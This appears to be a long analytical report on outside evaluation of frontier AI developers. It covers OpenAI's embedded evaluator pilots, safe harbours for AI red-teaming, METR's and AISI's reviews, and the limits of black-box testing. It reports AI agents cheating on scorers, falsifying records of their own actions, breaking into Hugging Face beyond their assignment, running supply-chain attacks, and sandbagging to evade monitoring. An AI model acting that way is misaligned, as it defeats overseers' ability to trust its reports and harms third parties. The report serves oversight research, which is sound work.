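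Protection from retaliation is harder to judge before anyone has published something unwelcome. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, so it cannot retaliate by withholding payment. But Transluce hopes for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI has not finalised the details. Transluce therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The pilots fall furthest short of the letter on access. Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods, whereas a senior safety researcher at OpenAI would not need permission for each conversation with a colleague or be limited to an agreed list of models. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why a particular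 file is missing.

Mowshowitz also objects to the choice of questions, because none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even with perfect access, the pilots would be evaluations, not an audit. This matters because OpenAI, as ITPro reports, presents them as support for its promise of an outside check under the White House Accord. The work on monitoring and on OpenAI's tests may provide part of that check, but hardly all of it.

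### The critics, and OpenAI's reply

thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

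Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He argues that embedded auditing only works if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thinks OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. All three researchers may hold a grievance against OpenAI for firing them, but Transluce's own account of its access supports their main complaint.

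Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to staff. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, whose pilots explicitly include researchers who can provide context. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company being investigated the final say over much of what the investigators examine.

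Other critics are milder. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, calls METR's scope "extremely narrow" but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz also welcomes the work, which he thinks nobody forced OpenAI to commission, and considers the partners credible and the questions useful. But he insists that it does not fulfil the pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and seek formal statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

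The reply is partly fair. The open letter calls for its conditions to become more standardised and says that far more work is needed. But by November OpenAI already had guidance from the letter's five conditions, METR's proposal and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, under which Transluce will document the conditions of its pilot. The lack of an industry standard also does not explain why evaluators cannot read any of Slack. Security concerns might, since employees' messages can contain trade secrets and customers' data. If that is the reason, OpenAI could start by opening only the channels where its safety teams discuss the models under assessment.

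Evaluators need time as well as access. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Access to Slack messages would have given them even more to read. Apollo's four months with six people is a large improvement, even if its access is narrower than Altman suggested.

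### Embedding beyond OpenAI

Although Anthropic made its pledge first, TecnoAndroid reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on the idea. METR did publish an assessment on 5 November of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. The open letter also cites social media posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedding evaluators, though such posts commit a company to very little.

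These pledges are voluntary, so a developer could send its evaluators away or never invite any. But supporters of embedding can also support a mandate. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation could use its legal right of access to place staff inside one of the largest developers for months. The letter's signatories describe embedding as a complement to wider oversight, and they also want broader access for independent researchers who work outside the companies.

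## The case for protecting anyone who tests in good faith

OpenAI chose the four organisations that run its embedded pilots. Some researchers think any company that chooses its own testers will choose too few, and ones who are too friendly to it. They want companies to protect everyone who follows fair rules when testing a public model, whether or not the company invited them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting it in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The letter asked for a legal safe harbour and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies would no longer pick their own evaluators. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent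 AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both requests.

### Why a few chosen testers miss flaws

Millions of people use these models, in many languages and for more purposes than any test team could list. Longpre and colleagues point to flaws that outsiders found only after release. Some models answered requests they were meant to refuse when the user wrote in a language with little training data. Others lost their safeguards when a customer retrained them through the developer's service.

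Security bug reports give some idea of what a crowd can find. OpenAI pays outsiders for them and rewarded 409 between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nobody knows how many of these bugs OpenAI's staff would have caught anyway, but it seems unlikely that a handful of invited teams would have found them all.

Invited testers may also do little testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and decides who gets which work, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers without contacts at a company may never hear back about an application.

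Companies have also shut out people who test without an invitation. The paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but describes only one case openly. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator copied existing works.

Such suspensions also affect researchers who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues say that some wait to see what others get away with, choose milder topics, or share their most sensitive findings only with friends. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre suggests that researchers may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

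This evidence is thin. It comes mostly from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors withhold the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and much of the research they praise went ahead without a safe harbour. Research that fear prevented is hard to count because researchers who gave up early are missing from the sample.

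A safe harbour would also do little about models that a company uses only internally, so it complements audits. Longpre and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for deeper access.

### What each side would promise

A company that adopts the legal safe harbour promises not to sue the researcher. It also treats testing under its disclosure rules as authorised under anti-hacking law and waives any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. These commitments do not bind prosecutors, and in some places generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose.

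Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and must not restrict a project to avoid embarrassing results. It also offers independent review of applications, appeals against suspension, and reinstatement for anyone it has wrongly penalised.

Both promises would cover any output that the company's usage policy forbids, so a study of racial bias or hate speech would qualify, as would a search for software bugs.

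In return for protection, researchers agree to test only the systems the company has listed, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and promptly report what they find. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues adapt the definition of good faith that the US Department of Justice uses for security research. The researcher must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety. If the company and the researcher disagree about whether she did so, a court can decide afterwards. They consider it most important that the company not have the final word, since it has an interest in calling its critics malicious.

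A court is too slow to settle whether an account should stay open, so the paper proposes two alternatives. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance, give them access under its own key, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Or the company could make the first decision and let an independent reviewer hear appeals.

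The paper's appendix sketches a process that combines registration with appeals. Researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, access key, project dates and the forbidden topics they will raise. If the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration and may suspend the account if they find none. If the project is registered, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether her requests fit the plan and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. The company can still suspend her if it has concerns, but it must explain them to her institution. She can then appeal, and should get an answer within a fair time, such as 30 days.

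This version would not protect everyone who tests in good faith. An artist like Southen, who has no university affiliation, could fail the check however carefully he worked. Registration also suits planned experiments better than the accidental discoveries that make a large crowd of testers useful. A company could reduce the problem by letting unaffiliated people register through a nonprofit, though somebody would have to pay for the vetting.

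### When one flaw affects several companies

A flaw found in one model may also exist in other companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore proposes three measures alongside legal protection: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to coordinate disclosure when several companies need to know.

Researchers currently have to coordinate reports to different companies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. A standard form would save the researcher some work and help each company reproduce the problem. The companies would still have to agree on how serious it was, and Anthropic believes there is no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak, according to SecurityBrief UK.

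An invented case shows how the proposals work together. Amara, a university linguist, wants to know whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests as reliably in minority languages as in English. On 1 March she registers her project with Rowan, a developer that has adopted both safe harbours. She lists ten languages to test and one type of dangerous request, help with breaking into computers.

On 12 March she finds that Rowan's model refuses all 50 of her requests in English but answers 34 of them in one of the other languages. She saves the prompts, the replies and the model's version number. She does not run the code on anyone's computer, since that could cause harm and the replies already show that the safeguard failed. She sends Rowan a report on 15 March.

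The next day, Rowan's monitoring flags her account. Staff find the registration, and her requests match it, but the number of requests makes them uneasy. They suspend the account and write to her head of department to explain why. Amara appeals on 17 March. The independent reviewer has until 16 April to decide, and restores the account on 2 April.

Amara suspects that a second developer, Hazel, has the same problem. Hazel has adopted neither safe harbour, so Amara could lose her account by checking. Instead, she gives the report to a coordinating body, which passes it to Hazel. Hazel's staff then reproduce the flaw.

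When the 90 days end on 13 June, Rowan has fixed its model but Hazel has not. Amara publishes the languages and the refusal rates, but holds back the exact prompts because they still work on Hazel's model. Readers learn that safeguards tested in English can fail in other languages, and the publicity gives Hazel a reason to fix its model quickly.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other firms, turned part of this proposal into standard terms when it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A firm that adopts the terms agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service and support them if a third party makes a claim. These commitments cover only AI systems the firm owns or controls.

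According to HackerOne, the terms cover not only security bugs but also tests for unintended outputs and for ways around a model's safeguards. The firm may not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practice and common standards. This process is weaker than independent review because nobody has the power to settle the dispute.

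HackerOne's published summary of the commitments also contains no promise to keep accounts open. A firm could honour the exemption from its terms by not suing Amara, but she might still have to argue that the exemption rules out suspending her account.

Firms must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, while its older safe harbour for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, had the older protection switched on in its former disclosure programme there, with no setting recorded for the AI one. That programme stopped taking new reports in May 2026, when Anthropic began directing them to a separate bug bounty, which may have different settings.

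### What the developers promise

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, not including xAI, and found that none fully protected safety research. OpenAI came closest, after it read an early draft of their proposal and extended its promise of protection to some research on model safety. The table gives the latest dated terms for four of the largest developers. The terms for Google and Meta come from the 2024 review and may have changed.

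| Developer | Date of the terms | What the legal promise covers | Harmful outputs and bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2024 | Security bugs and "model issues research" that follows its policy | Probably, but the scope is unclear |
| Anthropic | February 2025, still posted in June 2026 | Security bugs | No; it excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their replies |
| Google | March 2024 | Security research at most; the review's text and its table disagree | No |
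| Meta | March 2024 | Security and privacy flaws, including extraction of Llama 2's training data | No |

Anthropic and Meta also reserved the decision about good faith to themselves, which is the arrangement that Longpre and colleagues most want to end.

Anthropic's promise would not cover Amara's study. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but its policy does not protect the testing needed to find them. Anthropic may never have sued anyone over such a report, and probably has little wish to, but a cautious university lawyer would read the exclusion and advise against the project.

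OpenAI's promise looks better for her. In the July 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI offers safe harbour for research on "model issues" even though it does not normally pay for it. A company may tolerate more kinds of testing than its bounty covers. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, for example, excludes jailbreaks but pays for reports that an attacker can hijack someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

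For the most dangerous topics, both companies select their testers. Anthropic offers accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI runs a similar programme and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it would help the people the rules are meant to stop. A criminal could register as a researcher, ask a model for working attack code and, if caught, claim to have been testing the model.

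Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which others judge afterward. Anyone who uses the code, hides the flaw or breaks the law loses the protection and is no better off than before.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour. Someone prepared to attack a hospital is unlikely to have been deterred by the risk of a lawsuit over a chatbot's terms of service. If the police catch him, the company's promise will not protect him, because he did not meet its conditions.

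The reply is much weaker when the protection is against account suspension, because suspension can stop an attacker before he succeeds. Suppose each new prompt has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past a model's safeguards, independently of the others. An attacker banned after ten tries has about a 5% chance of success. If a false registration lets him make a thousand tries, his chance rises above 99%. A later finding of bad faith would end his protection, but by then he would almost certainly have the answer the safeguards were meant to block.

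A dishonest tester could also appear to follow every rule by reporting a minor flaw while keeping a serious one for himself. The company would see the same requests from him as from an honest tester.

Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them say "the challenge" for a technical safe harbour is telling researchers from attackers, and that someone may need to review exemptions in advance. They expect registration through trusted institutions to exclude the vast majority of malicious users. That is plausible, because a criminal would need an institution such as a university to vouch for him, but they report no trial of it. They also say the trade-off needs more empirical study.

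Suspensions are also an imperfect defence. A determined attacker can open another account, though the authors note that this is not trivial when a company bans credit cards and email addresses. More effective bans protect the public better, but they also do more harm to an honest researcher who is banned by mistake.

The best rule probably depends on the topic. Companies could protect research on political bias with few checks, because someone who falsely claims to be doing it gains almost nothing from an open account. Advance vetting seems justified for questions about biological weapons, where an impostor could gain a great deal. A company could require its approved testers to withhold dangerous details but still let them publish that the safeguards failed, how often, and how long the company took to fix them.

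## What outside reviews have found, and how far they can be trusted

The burdens that audits, embedding and safe harbours place on companies are easier to justify if outsiders find dangers that developers' own assessments miss. The 2026 reviews are somewhat encouraging, because outsiders found things the public had not known, and in one case their results ranked two models in the opposite order to the developer's. But it is much harder to tell whether the developers would have missed these things on their own.

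### METR's review of four companies

The broadest of these reviews is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It tested both the companies' internal models and public ones, and drew on a red-teaming exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated separately.

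METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The warning looks well judged after the Hugging Face breach in July, although OpenAI itself had launched the agents involved, so the breach was not quite the rogue deployment METR had described. No single developer could have assessed the whole industry this way, because developers cannot test their rivals' internal models.

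METR admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR pointed out a company's redactions only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot learn which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

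METR has since carried out a second exercise of this kind, which covers August to October 2026.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one decision by the evaluator. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual restrictions.

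Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, it used its draft submissions to learn about the hidden tests that determined its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to count tasks on which Sol had cheated.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows how the choice of rule affects this invented model's results and METR's real estimates for Sol.

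| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate in the invented case | METR's time horizon for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 3 of 10, or 30% | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leaves those attempts out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours |

The invented model's horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule, about 16 hours under the second, and above 16 hours under the last. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

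Both of the simpler rules have problems. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. That credit would be a serious mistake when judging whether the model can do research, but perhaps a smaller one when judging whether it can hack, since defeating a scoring system takes some of the same skill. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

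METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own evidence for the question that mattered most. Its clearest contribution was to explain publicly why its test no longer gave a reliable answer. The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. According to its list of work, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

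OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol had misbehaved. METR found these somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch a model cheating and concealing its mistakes would probably also catch something worse. This is plausible for a model that misbehaves openly, but METR accepts that a more careful one might escape the same monitoring. If a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR thinks ordinary testing before release could not show whether it had become safer or had learned to avoid detection.

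OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

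The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

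Their main sources were about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to get information about the automated scorer, so that they could fool it. The Decoder had described the goal as stealing the solutions to the test. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, which the test's creators estimate is true of roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs.

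The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would check how they got them. Hundreds of them attacked another company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more than hiding the answers better, which might have done little to stop them.

Most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators examined understood that the attack was outside their assignment, and very few held back. The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These were small experiments, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents hoped to trick the automated scorer, not people. The finding is still worrying because auditors of AI agents usually have to rely on such records.

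The investigators nearly relied on much poorer evidence. At the end of the two days originally planned, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The team later tested whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in the set.

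OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back and supplied transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. There is no sign that OpenAI had tried to hide the rest, and its own staff were still working out what had happened. But an outsider who sees only the files a company selects can easily mistake part of an incident for the whole. This team discovered the gap through the random sample.

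The team also could not run the main model involved in the attack, although OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact anything non-public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the published account notes it.

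Reuters also pointed out that the investigators admitted worrying about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This concern influenced their drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

Government testers have their own difficulties. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a routine cyber test in late July in which AISI gave AI agents live internet access. The agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause.

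On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would go outside its assignment to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI ran the test entirely in a simulation before Astra's public release and switched off the filters designed to block such activity. The testers first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

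Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it recognised that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. The result is harder to interpret because a human supervisor would presumably have refused, and Astra might then have stopped.

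OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was the safer model. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

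Both sets of results can be accurate, because the models faced different situations. Astra may have become better at staying within its target in the kind of test OpenAI built, but worse when a more elaborate attack looked like a way to complete the task. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

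This is probably the best evidence among these reviews that an outside test can correct a developer's view of its model. Someone who knew only the 0% score might have thought OpenAI had solved the problem. But AISI's 29.2% does not predict how often the released model would attack anyone, since OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to prevent such attacks.

### Why the results may not hold outside the test

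According to AISI, the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have recognised the simulation. A model that recognises a test could behave better, or it could behave worse because an attack on a simulated victim hurts nobody. Astra's outputs sometimes justified its actions on the grounds that the attack was not dangerous. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%.

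Investigators often look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but that may become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. METR and Redwood relied heavily on the reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, so they might have learned much less if that reasoning had been less revealing.

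Evaluators also often have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days but received four, after it had reduced the scope of its work. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects the problem to get worse.

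More days of testing would not help much if the models had too little computing power. AISI has found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test with a low limit can therefore miss abilities the agent has.

Even a successful test can be hard to relate to real life. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

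But AISI had set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and one of the usual Windows defences was switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that few organisations now run everything on their own premises, as this imaginary company did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

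Those conditions made the attack easier than many real ones. Others may have made it harder, since AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as the minimum the models can do. That seems right for this sort of network, but the results do not show how the models would perform against defenders who fight back.

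Finally, evaluators increasingly need AI to read the evidence. The agents that METR and Redwood used on the Hugging Face records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly malicious action in misleadingly mild terms.

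The choice of model made this worse, because about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. A model from another developer might have provided a more independent analysis, though OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's system to process its confidential records. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But a team of three could not have read everything in six days, so without AI most of the evidence would have gone unread.

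### Would the developers have found the problems anyway?

Nobody knows what the developers would have found without outside help, because none of these reviews included a comparison. The Hugging Face investigation comes close, because OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day METR and Redwood published their 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026). But METR says OpenAI's account drew partly on the outside investigation, so readers cannot tell what each side discovered. With Sol, OpenAI had found the internal incidents itself and passed them to METR.

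The two sets of tests on Astra are more independent, and their disagreement suggests that AISI added something. Even so, OpenAI might have run a similar simulation if AISI had not. The difference may have come from AISI's recent experience with the same kind of attack, and developers can also learn from published incidents.

Developers do miss problems with their own models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. This is strong evidence against relying on a company's monitoring alone, but the victim noticed the attack before any evaluator became involved. An outside reviewer would have done better only by examining the right system at the right time.

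The companies in these reviews also volunteered, so the industry as a whole may be worse than the reviews suggest. The Hugging Face investigation has the opposite bias, because OpenAI invited outsiders in after something went badly wrong. That week in July is not a sound basis for judging how OpenAI's agents usually behave.

Compulsory reviews would include the companies that don't take part now, but evaluators might get less cooperation. METR and Redwood got their fuller transcripts because OpenAI kept inviting them back, and its researchers made time for questions during an unusually busy period. Staff who expected their answers to lead to a fine might be more guarded, and an evaluator would then need a legal right to the records to learn as much.

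## How much access an evaluation needs

A legal right to a developer's records would leave open how much access evaluators should have, including whether they should be able to examine the model's internals. Evaluators usually want to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Developers resist, mainly because they worry about trade secrets and private data. When Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and make a detailed case for deeper access in their 2024 paper.

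### The argument against black-box testing

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a tester with only black-box access has to guess which ones matter. The tester can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). A developer that knows what the test contains can also adjust the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately either. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

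White-box access lets evaluators mount stronger attacks. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Evaluators can therefore sometimes get the benefit of gradients without the developer's weights. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but argue that evaluators need both kinds, since black-box attacks often read like ordinary language while many white-box attacks look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of.

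Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning therefore reveals abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

Access to activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. She could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but she might not ask about the topic on which it panders. With activations, she could train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to users' politics. But the classifier might just be too weak, and the paper describes these methods as imperfect.

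Some problems are easiest to find by looking outside the model, such as in its training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Evaluators who know which tests the developer ran can also spend their time on what those tests left out.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to the advantages of black-box access. They consider it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access exposes less of the developer's information than deeper access, and the same test works on models with quite different designs. They also claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That was reasonable for most AI systems in 2024, but it is no longer a safe assumption for frontier models, which sometimes recognise when they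 are being tested.

### What a clean set of tests can prove

Black-box testing has a statistical limit even if a model behaves the same way in testing as in ordinary use. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester sends *n* independent requests drawn from the same mix that users send. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

She wants to know how high the failure rate could be if all *n* answers were fine. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

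(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean queries, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 1 request in 1,000. She can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a model with that failure rate would still give 3,000 clean answers about 74% of the time (0.9999^3,000). She would need about 30,000 clean queries to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, a service that answered 10 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

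An evaluator may be able to run thirty thousand queries cheaply if a program can mark the answers, but probably couldn't afford that many if each one were an hours-long hacking task or needed a biologist to read the reply.

The bound also applies only to the mix of requests the tester sampled, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. A jailbreak that almost never appears in ordinary traffic may work every time for someone who knows it, so a low average failure rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists attack.

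### When the model suspects a test

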